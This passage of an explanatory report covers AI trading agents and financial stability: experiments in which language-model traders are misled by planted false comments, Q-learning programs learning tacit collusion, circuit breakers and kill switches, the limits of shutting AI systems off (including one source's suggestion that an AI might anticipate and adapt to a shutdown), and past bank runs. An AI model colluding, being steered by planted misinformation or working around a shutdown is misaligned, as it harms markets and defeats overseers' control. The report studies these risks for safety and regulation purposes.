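Acting alike is not always harmful. Ross and colleagues also simulated a market for one asset, in which language models traded alongside "noise traders" who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 a third of the way through the simulation, then fell to 90 at the two-thirds mark. The language models received a slightly inaccurate signal of that value.

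The more AI traders there were, the closer the price stayed to the true value. When they made up the whole market, the price was off by an average of 1.33 with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three, did worst because it placed the smallest orders for a given mispricing. With each model, the traders' similarity helped because they were all pushing the price toward the true value.

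Ross and colleagues then gave every trader the same eight comments in each round. All eight falsely claimed that the signal overstated the asset's value by 25–30%, and told traders to use a lower figure. When all the traders were language models, the average price error was now five to seven times as large as in a market with only noise traders. Every order had pushed the price towards the true value when the comments were bland and mixed, but with the false comments only 68% of Gemini's orders did, along with 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's, so most of Sonnet's orders made the price less accurate.

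This is a severe test, since the comments never stopped, nobody contradicted them, and they were close to instructions. The comparison with noise traders is also rather unfair, because a trader who buys and sells at random can't be misled. People might have done just as badly. The false tariff headline of April 2025 fooled many people until it was corrected minutes later, but Ross and colleagues did not test a correction. If many AI traders rely on the same source, correcting it might make them all reverse course at once.

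### Evidence that AI follows the crowd less

Hansen and Lee (2025) of the Federal Reserve System did compare AI with people, in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. They repeated a 2009 experiment in which 32 finance professionals took turns trading an asset. Each participant saw the earlier trades and a private hint, given as a colour, about whether the asset's value was high or low. A participant who ignored the hint and copied the earlier trades was herding. Hansen and Lee gave the same task to four language models, two from Anthropic and one each from Meta and Amazon, and averaged the results.

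| | Finance professionals | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that followed the private hint | 46–51% | 61–97% |
| Decisions that ignored the hint because of earlier trades | About 20% | 0–9% |

The ranges cover different versions of the experiment. When the models did ignore their hint, they tended to trade against the crowd, which would dampen a bubble.

The models also relied too much on their hints. Earlier trades contain information, so a trader who wants to maximise profit should sometimes follow them. When Hansen and Lee added guidance on how to trade for maximum profit, the models disregarded their hints when that was the better choice, but they were still reluctant to herd. Financial firms would probably give their trading agents similar guidance, so this version may be closer to real use.

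Other studies suggest that AI traders could produce smaller bubbles. Hansen and Lee describe an experiment by Henning and colleagues (2025) in which language-model traders tended to keep an asset's price near its fundamental value. The traders could calculate that value because they knew the expected dividends and the interest rate. Nobody can calculate a real company's value with much confidence when it depends on profits over the next ten years.

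These findings contradict Ross and colleagues less than they seem to. Hansen and Lee define herding as setting aside one's own information to copy others. Traders who follow their own information will still act alike if they all have the same information. AI traders could therefore herd less than people and still all sell at once after a false report. Hansen and Lee note that their models' responses vary less than people's.

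Small details could also impair the models' judgement. The original experiment used neutral colours for the hints. Using green for a probably high value and red for a probably low one made little difference, but when Hansen and Lee swapped the two, the models made very few rational decisions. They had apparently picked up the human habit of treating green as good news. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave more alike if similarity rises with capability.

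### Collusion without an agreement

Jakubowski reports that Hall's November warning about trading agents also covered collusion. The best-known evidence comes from *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, by Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji (2025). In their simulated market, a few traders know something about an asset's value that others don't. If these traders compete hard, their orders quickly push the price to its proper level and use up their own profits. They all earn more if each holds back, because the price then reflects less of what they know.

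Dou, Goldstein and Ji had Q-learning programs play the informed traders. The programs could not communicate and had no instructions to cooperate, yet they learned to trade less aggressively and earned more than they would have under competition.

This happened in two ways. When there was little random trading, the programs could tell from the price that one of them had traded too heavily. They learned to respond by trading heavily themselves, which made it unprofitable to stop holding back. When there was a lot of random trading, they could not tell, but a program that traded aggressively sometimes made a large loss through bad luck and avoided aggressive trading from then on. This bias is much like the one in the fund experiment, as Anand and colleagues point out. But holding back raised the programs' profits, whereas redeeming made the fund investors worse off.

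Collusion of this kind makes prices less informative and the market less liquid. It does not cause a crash by itself, but a large seller does more damage when liquidity is low. It would also be hard to police, because competition authorities usually look for evidence of an agreement, such as an email or a phone call between rivals, and here there is none. Stopping it might require changing how the programs learn, which takes much longer than switching them off.

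### From simulated markets to real ones

None of these experiments includes a full cascade, since they leave out borrowing, forced sales and the links between assets. They test whether traders would move together at the start, but provide little evidence about how far prices would fall afterwards. Even modest correlation could be serious in a heavily indebted market close to its threshold, as with the second fund in the fire sale. A market with larger financial buffers might withstand much more.

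The simulated traders are also simpler than anything a large firm would use. Firms would add their own data, instructions and loss limits, which could make their agents more varied than 30 copies of one model with one prompt. But the simulation results change with the colour of a hint or the framing of a prompt, so they are hard to extend to systems that differ in many other ways. Real trading can't yet show whether AI traders act alike under stress either, because so few firms let agents start trades with little human involvement.

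The experiments are therefore good evidence that programs that each work as designed can withdraw from a sound fund at the same time, and that better models can make a market worse when they all receive the same false information. But the experiments are poor evidence of how often this would happen or how severe it would be. Hansen and Lee's results are equally poor evidence that AI will calm markets.

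Officials have become more worried, but their statements don't fill this gap. In his 2024 speech, Hall feared that some neural networks could make the market "more brittle and highly correlated" if they took over trading. In October 2025, he told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time, Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. His November 2026 warning is still about what agents could do.

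US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr raised the risks of herd-like trading and collusion in a speech four days later, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. It also reports that 87% of the contacts in a Federal Reserve survey named AI as a salient risk to the financial system. But their worries included cyber attacks, the financing of AI companies and disappointing AI profits, so the figure is weak evidence of whether trading agents would act alike.

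The Bank of England is running its own simulations and working with counterparts abroad on how agents might affect trading, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). The most useful test would probably be to give the same stressful scenario to the systems firms actually use, with their real instructions and limits, and compare the orders. Ross and colleagues call for similar audits, which would measure how closely models' behaviour matches across a whole market. Anand and colleagues want firms to disclose which types of AI they use and how they trained them. They also want safeguards, such as circuit breakers and trading halts, that work whatever type of AI places the orders.

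## Trading halts, kill switches and the cost of switching off

Most of the safeguards that Anand and colleagues ask for already exist. A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically pauses or slows activity when a measured quantity crosses a limit, and it works the same way whether a person, a fixed rule or an AI agent placed the orders. Markets have several, ranging from a check on a single order to a halt in trading of every American share, and their record at pausing trading is fairly good. But switching off a system that a bank or a payment network relies on can do more harm than the original fault.

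### Checks on a single order

The narrowest control is a pre-trade limit. Before an order leaves the firm, software compares its price and size with set limits and rejects it in a fraction of a second if it exceeds them. In the United States, the SEC's market access rule of 2010 requires brokers to have such checks, which must catch obvious mistakes, such as duplicate orders, and cap the total credit or capital that each customer can use. The check works even if nobody notices a problem, and the firm can resume simply by correcting the order and sending it again. These limits come closest to the prevention that Nagaraj and Lee want, since they act before a trade happens.

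Order limits fail if the firm sets them too loosely or lets staff click past them. On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistakenly created a basket of orders worth $444 billion. According to the FCA's 2024 penalty notice, the bank's controls blocked $255 billion of the basket and passed the other $189 billion to an execution program. The trader had dismissed a pop-up containing 711 warnings. The program sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe in the roughly 15 minutes before the trader cancelled the order. A hard limit on the size of a basket would have stopped all of it.

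European Union rules on algorithmic trading also require a firm's system to disable a program after it has applied the same strategy a set number of times. The program stays off until a designated employee turns it back on. This is a good defence against the kind of failure that nearly destroyed Knight Capital, whose router kept filling orders that were already complete.

### A firm's kill switch

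Pre-trade limits apply to individual orders or to their running total, so a faulty program can still do damage with orders that each look normal. The firm then needs a kill switch. The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires trading firms to be able to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at any or all of the exchanges they use. They must also know which program, trader or client is responsible for each order, because otherwise they could only cancel everything. Exchanges need a similar control, partly so they can cancel orders for members whose own systems are too broken to do it.

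Cancelling orders takes very little time, but a person usually has to decide to do it. The EU rules require a firm's monitoring system to raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. They don't set a loss at which staff must press the switch, so the decision can take far longer than the alert and the cancellation combined. The American rule doesn't mention kill switches, although exchanges offer them to members.

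Firms largely decide for themselves how to resume trading. The EU requires them to plan how they would shut down a program and manage the orders and positions left over.

### Price bands and market-wide halts

Price bands apply to everyone who trades a share. In the American version, called Limit Up-Limit Down, software averages a share's trade prices over the previous five minutes and sets a band around that average. The band is normally 5% either side for the largest companies and 10% for most others, with wider bands for very cheap shares. In the Flash Crash, selling could move to exchanges that had not slowed down. Since the bands began in 2013, no exchange may carry out a trade outside them, so sellers can't avoid the limit by moving to another exchange.

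A share can still fall by more than 5%, because the band moves with the average. But if sellers are offering shares at the bottom of the band and nobody buys enough of them within 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the share pauses trading in it everywhere for five minutes. The same happens at the top of the band when buyers can't find sellers. Trading then restarts with an auction, which collects orders and sets one price that matches as many of them as possible.

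The broadest trading halt covers the whole American stock market. If the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading stops for 15 minutes, and it stops for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%. Neither fall triggers a halt at or after 3:25 pm, so trading continues to the normal close at 4:00. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day, whatever the time. Trading in futures and options on shares stops too.

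In 2010, the first of these halts required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones, not the S&P 500. The Dow was down just over 9% at the worst moment of the Flash Crash, which did not trigger it. The S&P 500 was down 8.6% at its lowest, so a repeat at the same time of day would now trigger the 7% halt.

| Brake | What it measures | Who or what triggers it | Speed | How trading resumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
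| Pre-trade limit | Price, size and total exposure of a firm's orders | The firm's software | A fraction of a second | The firm corrects the order and resends it |
| Kill switch | Whatever the firm monitors, such as losses or message rates | Usually the firm's staff | Almost instant once someone decides | The firm decides |
| Price band | A share's price against its five-minute average | Software at the exchanges | Blocks trades instantly, pauses after 15 seconds | An auction after at least five minutes |
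| Market-wide halt | The S&P 500 against the previous day's close | Automatic rule across exchanges | Seconds | Auctions after 15 minutes, or the next trading day |

Europe has no equivalent of the last row. Its exchanges interrupt trading in individual shares, usually for a few minutes, using thresholds that each exchange sets itself.

### Trading through the night

The American bands and market-wide halts were designed for a trading day from 9:30 am to 4:00 pm, and at the start of 2026 neither operated outside those hours. But exchanges have been moving towards trading almost around the clock. In November 2024 the SEC approved a new exchange, 24X, that planned to trade 23 hours a day on weekdays, and Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange have planned similar hours.

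Futures on the S&P 500 already trade overnight under a different rule, which stops them from trading more than 7% above or below a reference price but lets trading continue within that limit. If overnight share trading grows without common price bands, a seller could push a share's price down in a way that no exchange would allow during the day. There would also be fewer buyers, and fewer staff to decide whether something had gone wrong.

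On 5 August 2024, while Japanese shares were crashing, heavy trading overwhelmed Blue Ocean, an American overnight trading platform that many South Korean investors used during their own daytime. This caused an unplanned halt. Trades already made on the platform were lost, and customers didn't know what they owned. South Korea's financial regulator counted around 90,000 affected accounts.

The other is the London Metal Exchange's nickel market on 8 March 2022. The price more than doubled, to above $100,000 a tonne, in the early hours, London time. The exchange had price bands, but according to the FCA, which fined it £9.2 million in 2025, fairly junior staff on the night shift widened and then suspended them, which sped up the rise. Price bands that staff can suspend are reliable only if those staff understand what the bands are for. Senior managers stopped trading at 8:15 am and cancelled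 all of that day's trades. The market stayed shut for a week, and when it reopened, a technical fault let some trades through at prices beyond the new daily limit.

### When halts cause trouble

On 24 August 2015, price bands worked as designed in single shares and funds but made the overall market harder to trade. The SEC staff's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) counted 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds, mostly exchange-traded funds, which hold many shares but trade like a single one. Trading firms normally keep such a fund's price close to the value of its shares by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. When some of the shares are paused or haven't opened, the firms can't value the fund or protect themselves against losses, so they trade less or stop.

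As a result, some funds traded at strange prices. One fund that tracks the S&P 500 was down about 26% at its lowest point, while another that tracks the same index was never down as much as 8%. Some pauses also interrupted the recovery. If a fund reopened far too low, its new price band was set around that wrong price, so buyers pushing the price back up soon hit the top of the band and triggered another pause.

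The market-wide halt was not triggered because the S&P 500 was down by little more than 5%. Many shares had not opened, and the index still counted them at Friday's closing price. A circuit breaker can fail because its input is out of date. The exchanges later changed the reopening rules so that other exchanges wait for the listing exchange, and its auction has more room to find a price.

China's experience was worse. From the start of January 2016, a 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index fell by 5% shortly after 1:10 pm, and its loss reached 7% about six minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January, the index fell by 5% within 15 minutes of the market opening, and its loss reached 7% about two minutes after the pause ended. The regulator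 withdrew the rule that evening, after four trading days.

Traders may have sold because the halt was close, which economists call a magnet effect. Someone who needs cash today and sees the index down 6% has a reason to sell before trading halts at 7%, and selling pushes the index further toward that threshold.

Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing showed in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024) that this can happen without panic or an urgent need for cash. Their model has two groups of investors, one more optimistic than the other. The optimists borrow money to hold extra shares, which is safe as long as they can sell a few whenever the price falls. They can't sell once the market closes, so they have to sell the extra shares beforehand. The buyers are the pessimists, who will pay only what they think the shares are worth.

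As a simplified example, suppose optimists value a share at 100 and pessimists value it at 96. The optimists have most of the money, so the price is close to 100. A halt will close the market if the price falls to 93. Without the halt, news would have to lower the optimists' valuation by 7% for the price to reach 93. With the halt, news that lowers everyone's valuation by about 3% is enough, because the pessimists then value the share at about 93 and the optimists have to sell to them.

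Chen and colleagues found that the halt lowers prices, raises volatility and makes the market more likely to reach the trigger. It raises volatility most when the pessimists hold little of the wealth and the market would otherwise be calm. But in their model the market stays closed for the rest of the day, which is harsher than a 15-minute pause. The model also leaves out the usual reasons for a halt, such as faulty programs, false news and buyers who need a few minutes to arrive, so it measures the harm a halt does without accounting for these reasons.

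The American halts of March 2020 are the best test of short trading halts. Trading stopped for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 fell by 7% on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March. On the 16th, the index fell that far within one second of the opening. The fall did not reach 13% on any of the four days, although it came within about a point on the 16th. A working group of exchanges and trading firms reported in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended and found no significant magnet effect.

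That result is fairly encouraging, but the exchanges were evaluating their own rule, and four halts in ten days are effectively one episode. Shares also kept falling until 23 March, when the Federal Reserve announced huge new support for lending, so the halts gave people time but did not end the crash.

The gap between the thresholds probably explains much of the difference from China. After an American pause at 7%, prices had to fall another six percentage points to trigger the next one, which would also have lasted only 15 minutes. In China, only two points separated a short pause from a halt until the next day. The CSI 300 had also moved by 5% or more on several days in 2015, so the rule was likely to interrupt trading on ordinary bad days.

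### Why switching off is different

A market halt stops everyone from trading at once but leaves their computers running, whereas a kill switch stops one firm's system while the rest of the market keeps moving. Suppose a firm has bought $200 million of shares and its program is halfway through selling $200 million of futures to protect itself when someone presses the kill switch. The switch cancels the remaining orders, but the firm still holds all the shares. That leaves $100 million unprotected, so a 3% fall would cost the firm $3 million. This may still be much better than leaving a faulty program running, but it gives staff a reason to hesitate, which adds to the time to halt.

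Danielsson's lecture slides, *AI and financial stability* (2025), list several limits of kill switches for AI. Traditional circuit breakers suspend trading, but other systems may depend on an AI to function, so shutting it down might cause more disruption. Many AIs at different institutions may be interacting, and an AI might anticipate a shutdown and adapt to it. The slides give no evidence for these points, and the evidence elsewhere is uneven. Anticipation, for instance, doesn't require AI, since the investors in Chen and colleagues' paper anticipate a halt just from knowing the rule.

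Dependence is the best supported of his points, and payments are the clearest case. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) cover a February meeting of a group that the Bank and the FCA set up with firms and academics. Some members asked whether a kill switch might stop a system but also impede payments across the financial system. The minutes record the opinions of unnamed members, not a finding, but a kill switch could have this effect. Banks use incoming payments to fund outgoing ones. If a large bank stops sending payments because it has switched off the software that checks them, other banks may run short of cash even though their own systems are working.

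The Bank of England has had a comparable failure without any AI. On 20 October 2014, its settlement system, which handles large payments between banks, was down for about nine hours after a routine change. The Bank kept the system open late and settled all the day's payments, worth about £289 billion, but some people buying houses had to wait. The Bank had a separate back-up system but did not switch to it.

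The Cabinet Office's *Technological failure at a UK critical financial market infrastructure*, a scenario in the government's register of national risks, warns that a long outage at one of these systems could threaten financial stability because many of them have no ready substitute.

A day without share trading is much less disruptive. On 1 October 2020, a hardware fault closed the Tokyo Stock Exchange for the whole day, and trading resumed normally the next morning. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, lists a trading outage and a runaway algorithm among the consequences of AI that matter but are not systemic. A market halt is therefore a poor guide to how much disruption halting other systems would cause.

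### Backups, restarts and what keeps running

The Tokyo closure also shows how backups complicate control. A second device should have taken over automatically, but a wrong setting prevented it. The exchange could have restarted the same day, but it stayed shut because it had already accepted orders that morning and brokers were not ready to sort out which ones still counted.

A backup can also undo a shutdown. Firms often keep a standby server that takes over when it stops receiving a regular signal from the main one. If staff disconnect the main server because its program is faulty, the signal stops, and the standby may start running the same faulty program. A kill switch therefore has to block the standby as well, or stop the orders at the broker or the exchange.

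Stopping the source of a failure can also leave the damage in place. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers and withdrew it 78 minutes later. The withdrawal protected computers that had not yet received the update, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million had, and many of those crashed every time they started. Staff often had to go to each machine and delete a file by hand, which took days. Breeden cites this case because AI is now uncovering many software weaknesses that firms have to patch quickly, and the patches can cause disruption. She wants authorities to treat trouble at several firms at once as more likely than they have in the past.

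Restarting a system can cause a new failure. An outage at Amazon Web Services, the cloud company, disrupted Lloyds Banking Group in October 2025, according to Vixio's *Resilience is Becoming a Core Strategic Imperative for the UK Payments Ecosystem*. Amazon's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains that two automated processes interfered with each other and erased the internet address of a widely used database. Engineers restored the address by hand in under three hours, but by then a system that manages Amazon's servers had a backlog it could not clear. Engineers had to hold back new requests while they restarted that system piece by piece. Customers could not reliably start new servers until about 14 hours after the outage began.

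Cutting off an AI model can slow the release of new trading programs without stopping those already in use. *AIDA* (2026) compares a registry of 5,868 outages at AI providers with automated trading on Ethereum, a public blockchain. It covers traders who profit from the order in which the network processes transactions. On the day of an eight-hour AI outage, the number of accounts releasing new programs for this kind of trading fell to about two thirds of its usual level, but the programs already in use kept trading.

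So if a regulator ordered AI companies to cut off traders, the order would slow the writing of new programs, but existing programs would keep running unless they consult the model for each decision. The same finding is good for resilience, because those traders could have kept trading if their AI supplier had gone offline.

Banks can depend on a supplier much more closely. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper on British finance, points out that an AI system can be accurate, fair and well supervised and still be a severe liability if an important service relies on one outside provider and the firm has never rehearsed carrying on without it. The paper proposes ranking each AI system by how critical it is and how easily the firm could replace it. It also warns of silent degradation, where a model gets worse without going offline. A fallback that starts only when the model stops responding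 would not activate in that case.

### How often anybody presses stop

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that disconnecting a model is a practical safeguard in many settings. Difficulties arise when the activity has spread across several systems or organisations, or when other people have already acted on the model's outputs. For a shutdown to work, someone has to identify the danger in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. At Knight Capital, the danger was traceable to a router that staff could reach, and they could probably have shut it down without creating a greater hazard, but they took too long to identify the danger.

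*The Law of Stop* (2026) examined how often AI systems are stopped when they are involved in harm. Of 1,400 reports of such harm, it excluded 187 in which the AI was incidental. In 972 of the remaining 1,213, or about 80%, nobody and nothing stopped the system, and either it kept running or the harm ended on its own.

Many of these harms left nothing to stop, so the 80% figure is not a failure rate for off switches. A fatal crash in a Tesla running on Autopilot, for example, was over in moments. The collection also comes from reported incidents, and people seldom report a system that someone halted before it hurt anybody. The study does show that people outside a company can order a stop. California suspended the driverless testing permit of the car company Pony.ai in 2021, and a halt order covered facial recognition in the São Paulo metro.

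### Market-wide guardrails for AI

In her June speech, Breeden asked whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She was posing a research question, not yet proposing a plan. The Bank is experimenting with simulations with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank to learn which features of AI agents lead them to herd.

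It isn't clear what such a guardrail would measure. If it reacts to falling prices, America's existing halts already do that, and the main gap is in the places and hours they don't cover. If it is meant to stop only faulty AI, someone has to identify within seconds which orders come from AI and which AI is faulty. Exchanges' public data doesn't show whether an AI agent chose an order. Stopping every AI trader might also remove the buyers that a falling market needs, as happened in the Flash Crash when many firms paused trading.

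A price trigger would miss some failures in any case. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June distinguish two kinds of contagion. One could spread within minutes of an outage at a provider. The other would come from similar errors that build up gradually at many firms, and might become visible only when someone compares the firms. The consortium of firms and academics proposed that each firm identify the type of failure, find the signals that reveal it, decide on the least evidence needed for a diagnosis, and contain it with controls chosen in advance. That could save staff a long debate during an incident, but the minutes set no time limits, and comparing firms depends on reporting that the consortium suggests should be voluntary.

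Danielsson proposes adding buyers instead of stopping sellers. A central bank would commit in advance to lend or buy automatically once prices had dropped by a set amount. This would remove the incentive for trading programs to settle on a strategy that makes money only if prices fall further. He accepts that firms could exploit a badly designed version, for instance by taking more risk because they expect a rescue. The threshold is also hard to choose, because a small price drop would encourage that behaviour and a large one may come after forced selling has done its damage.

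### Tiered breakers for groups of agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes ways to slow or halt a future market in which AI agents hire and pay one another. Software would monitor the market for warning signs, such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents or one group taking an unusual share of the computing power. The first response would be mild and local, such as raising fees or limiting how many requests the fastest agents may make. The last would be to pause all non-essential agent activity. Full operation would resume only after people had analysed what happened, classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

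Starting with a speed limit makes sense because slowing each step of a cascade from a second to a minute gives people sixty times as long to respond. The limit doesn't bring the branching ratio below 1, so the cascade keeps growing unless people use the extra time to intervene. A mild first step might weaken the magnet effect, since an agent about to face a higher fee has less reason to rush than one about to lose all access. Nobody has tested this with AI agents.

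Tomašev and colleagues also require that authorised overseers be able to interrupt any agent. Because an agent may have passed parts of its task to others, the market has to keep track of everything the agent started. Automated systems may have to do some of the interrupting, since they can react faster than people. Because an alarm may be false, they also ask for a safe way to resume.

The paper sets no thresholds and doesn't define which activity is essential, and that definition would be the hardest thing to agree on in a payment system. Its agents also operate in a closed market, separate from the open internet and real finance, where each has a registered identity tied to a legal owner. Today's agents work through ordinary accounts at many firms, so no one could apply such a pause to all of them, and any agent outside the scheme would keep running.

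### Rules for critical suppliers

If many firms rent the same model, one fault at the supplier could hit all of them. British law lets the Treasury designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. A designated company has to assess itself every year, test how it would cope with severe scenarios and rehearse its response to incidents. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) expect all the major AI model suppliers to become candidates for designation once financial firms depend on them.

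The Treasury has had the power to designate big technology companies since 2025. Ministers told Parliament's Treasury Committee that after more than a year they had not designated any, according to City AM's *UK financial system exposed to ‘serious harm’ from AI risks*. The committee wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026.

Reed and colleagues see two further weaknesses. Many suppliers are foreign, and their governments may object. The regulator also has to piece together system-wide risks from many firms' reports, and may lack the expertise. They suggest the law might require the big AI companies to do that analysis instead. Microsoft, an obvious candidate for designation, funded their research. Even a perfectly run regime would mostly make suppliers more reliable, and wouldn't give a bank a second model to switch to or set out when to turn off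 the first.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to a duty to stop. It requires firms using a high-risk AI system to suspend its use when they have reason to think the system may pose a risk, and Reed and colleagues regard this duty as absolute. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness, but not trading programs. The EU has delayed the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A bank can suspend a credit model in practice only if staff or simpler rules can take over its decisions the same day.

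Breeden's recovery proposals address this more directly than the supplier rules do. Besides the separate backups and the sharing of basic functions between institutions, she raises the possibility of requiring firms to be able to rebuild their core systems quickly from "bare metal" (empty machines). That would help when a fault or an attacker has corrupted the backups too. She presents these as open questions and gives no costs, deadlines or target recovery times. One bank can take over another's payments only if it already has up-to-date records of the customers' balances, and somebody has to pay for capacity that sits idle almost every day of the year.

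Better evidence on fallbacks is coming. In April, the Bank of England began testing how financial firms would cope with losing a cloud provider and other suppliers, according to its web page on the *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*. Participation is voluntary, and the Bank will not publish its findings until the summer of 2027.

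## Bank runs and past financial crises

Trading halts and kill switches end a cascade by blocking the next action. Governments have ended many bank runs by removing the reason to withdraw, so that depositors could still take out their money but no longer wanted to. Some economists now propose that central banks automatically do something similar for cascades among AI systems. Past crises are the best evidence on whether that could work, although the officials who handled them usually had at least a night to decide what to do.

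### How fear can sink a sound bank

Suppose 100 people each deposit $1,000 in a bank. The bank keeps $20,000 in cash and lends out the other $80,000, which borrowers will repay with 5% interest. If the bank has to sell loans in a hurry, buyers pay only 75 cents for each dollar lent.

If 20 people withdraw, the cash covers them and the loans cover everyone else. If 40 withdraw, the bank needs another $20,000 and has to sell about $26,700 of loans to get it. The loans it still holds will bring in $56,000, but it owes the remaining depositors $60,000. Once more than 30 people withdraw, those who wait lose money, and after 80 withdrawals nothing is left for the other 20.

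So a depositor who expects more than 30 withdrawals should withdraw too, even if they are sure every borrower will repay. Depositors cause a run if most of them expect one, and there is no run if most expect calm. Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig gave the classic account in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983).

If the government credibly guarantees all deposits, people who wait lose nothing, so one withdrawal no longer gives anyone else a reason to withdraw. The guarantee applies to all depositors at once, so officials don't have to trace the withdrawals or find out which rumour started them. In this example the guarantee also costs the government nothing, because the bank no longer has to sell its loans early and they bring in enough to cover the deposits. If the loans were bad and would bring in only $60,000, the guarantee would still stop the run, but the government would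 have to pay the remaining $20,000.

Diamond and Dybvig also considered halting withdrawals. If the bank commits to stop paying after 20 withdrawals, it never has to sell loans cheaply, so nobody needs to rush. But if 25 people need their money for rent that day, five can't pay their rent. A halt works well only if the bank knows how many people really need cash.

The 2007 run on Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, showed how much the terms of a guarantee matter. On the evening of 13 September, the BBC reported that the lender had asked the Bank of England for emergency support. The news frightened savers, and queues formed outside Northern Rock's branches the next morning. Deposit insurance at the time covered only the first £2,000 in full and 90% of the next £33,000, so savers had good reason to queue. The government guaranteed all the bank's deposits on 17 September, and the queues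 soon disappeared.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and their investors. When interest rates were low, it had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lose value when rates rise. For instance, a ten-year bond that pays 1.5% a year is worth about 80% of its face value once new bonds pay 4%. By the end of 2022, SVB's unrealised losses on the bonds it planned to keep were about $15 billion, nearly as much as its capital. About 94% of its deposits were above the $250,000 limit for American deposit insurance.

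On the evening of Wednesday 8 March 2023, SVB announced that it had lost $1.8 billion by selling bonds and wanted to raise new capital. Axios' *Senators grill former SVB CEO over "fatally mismanaged" bank* (2023) reported that customers withdrew $42 billion in ten hours on Thursday. This was about a quarter of the bank's deposits, and customers had requested another $100 billion for Friday. California's banking regulator closed SVB on Friday morning.

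SVB's former chief executive, Greg Becker, told the Senate that rumours had spread quickly online after the press compared the bank with Silvergate, a failing bank with many crypto customers (Fortune, 2023). The Federal Reserve (2023) called the failure a textbook case of mismanagement, though it also faulted its own supervisors. Becker had an interest in blaming rumours, but the two accounts are compatible. The bank's losses gave depositors a reason to leave, and online messages may have helped them all leave on the same day.

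### What Twitter added

*Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (Cookson, Fox and colleagues, 2023) tested whether Twitter worsened the bank distress of March 2023. Hourly withdrawal data are unavailable (Cookson, 2024), so the study used banks' share prices instead, on the assumption that investors would sell a bank's shares if they thought its depositors were leaving.

The researchers collected about 5.4 million tweets that mentioned banks by their stock-market symbols between January 2020 and 13 March 2023. Tweets during a run could be a reaction to falling prices, so they ranked banks by how much people had tweeted about them beforehand. In the latest version of the paper, from August 2025, banks with many earlier tweets lost 4.3 percentage points more of their market value during the run than similar banks with few. For example, if a bank with few earlier tweets lost 20%, a similar bank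 with many would have lost 24.3%.

The effect was larger at banks that already had the classic weaknesses, and these banks also lost more deposits over the quarter. During the run, heavy Twitter attention over the previous four hours predicted further losses, particularly when people retweeted the messages widely. Negative wording did not make the risk worse. A platform that tried to slow a run by removing alarming posts might therefore be choosing posts by the wrong criterion.

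These estimates have changed substantially. In a June 2023 draft, Cookson and colleagues put the extra loss at 6.6 points and found that negative tweets did move prices. The design also can't rule out every other difference between banks that people tweet about and banks they ignore, although the researchers controlled for many.

The result is mostly about the spread of trouble to other banks, and it doesn't show how much of SVB's own run came from Twitter. In The Conversation, the researchers report that tweets with SVB's stock symbol jumped at about 9 am New York time on 9 March, about two and a half hours before tweets that used the bank's name. This is consistent with investors raising the alarm and depositors following. But many depositors knew one another and had the same investors. In American Banker's *Twitter helped kill Silicon Valley Bank. Are other banks at risk?*, a banking lawyer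 says the public can't know whether depositors got their information from Twitter or from private WhatsApp and Slack channels.

### One weekend in March

Closing SVB stopped the run there but not at other banks. Signature Bank in New York lost about a fifth of its deposits within hours on Friday 10 March. Regulators closed it too, and at 6:15 pm on Sunday 12 March the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) announced that all depositors at both banks would have access to all their money on Monday.

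The Federal Reserve also offered banks loans of up to a year against the face value of their bonds. A bank could borrow $100 against a bond that would sell for only $80, so it didn't have to sell at a loss to pay depositors. The loans addressed the problem in the first example, where forced sales turn a shortage of cash into real losses.

The FDIC first estimated that SVB's failure would cost its insurance fund about $20 billion, and it later charged other banks for protecting the uninsured depositors. Officials had not named any other bank in the guarantee, so big depositors elsewhere didn't know whether they would be protected too. First Republic, a San Francisco bank, lost about $100 billion of deposits in the first quarter, even though 11 large banks had deposited $30 billion with it to show confidence. It failed on 1 May.

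### What digital banking changed

Becker compared SVB with Washington Mutual, which lost $19 billion in deposits over 16 days in 2008, according to The Daily Upside's *Ex-SVB Bank Chief*. SVB lost about 35 times as much per day. SVB's customers could withdraw money from their phones instead of queuing at a branch, and could see other people doing the same.

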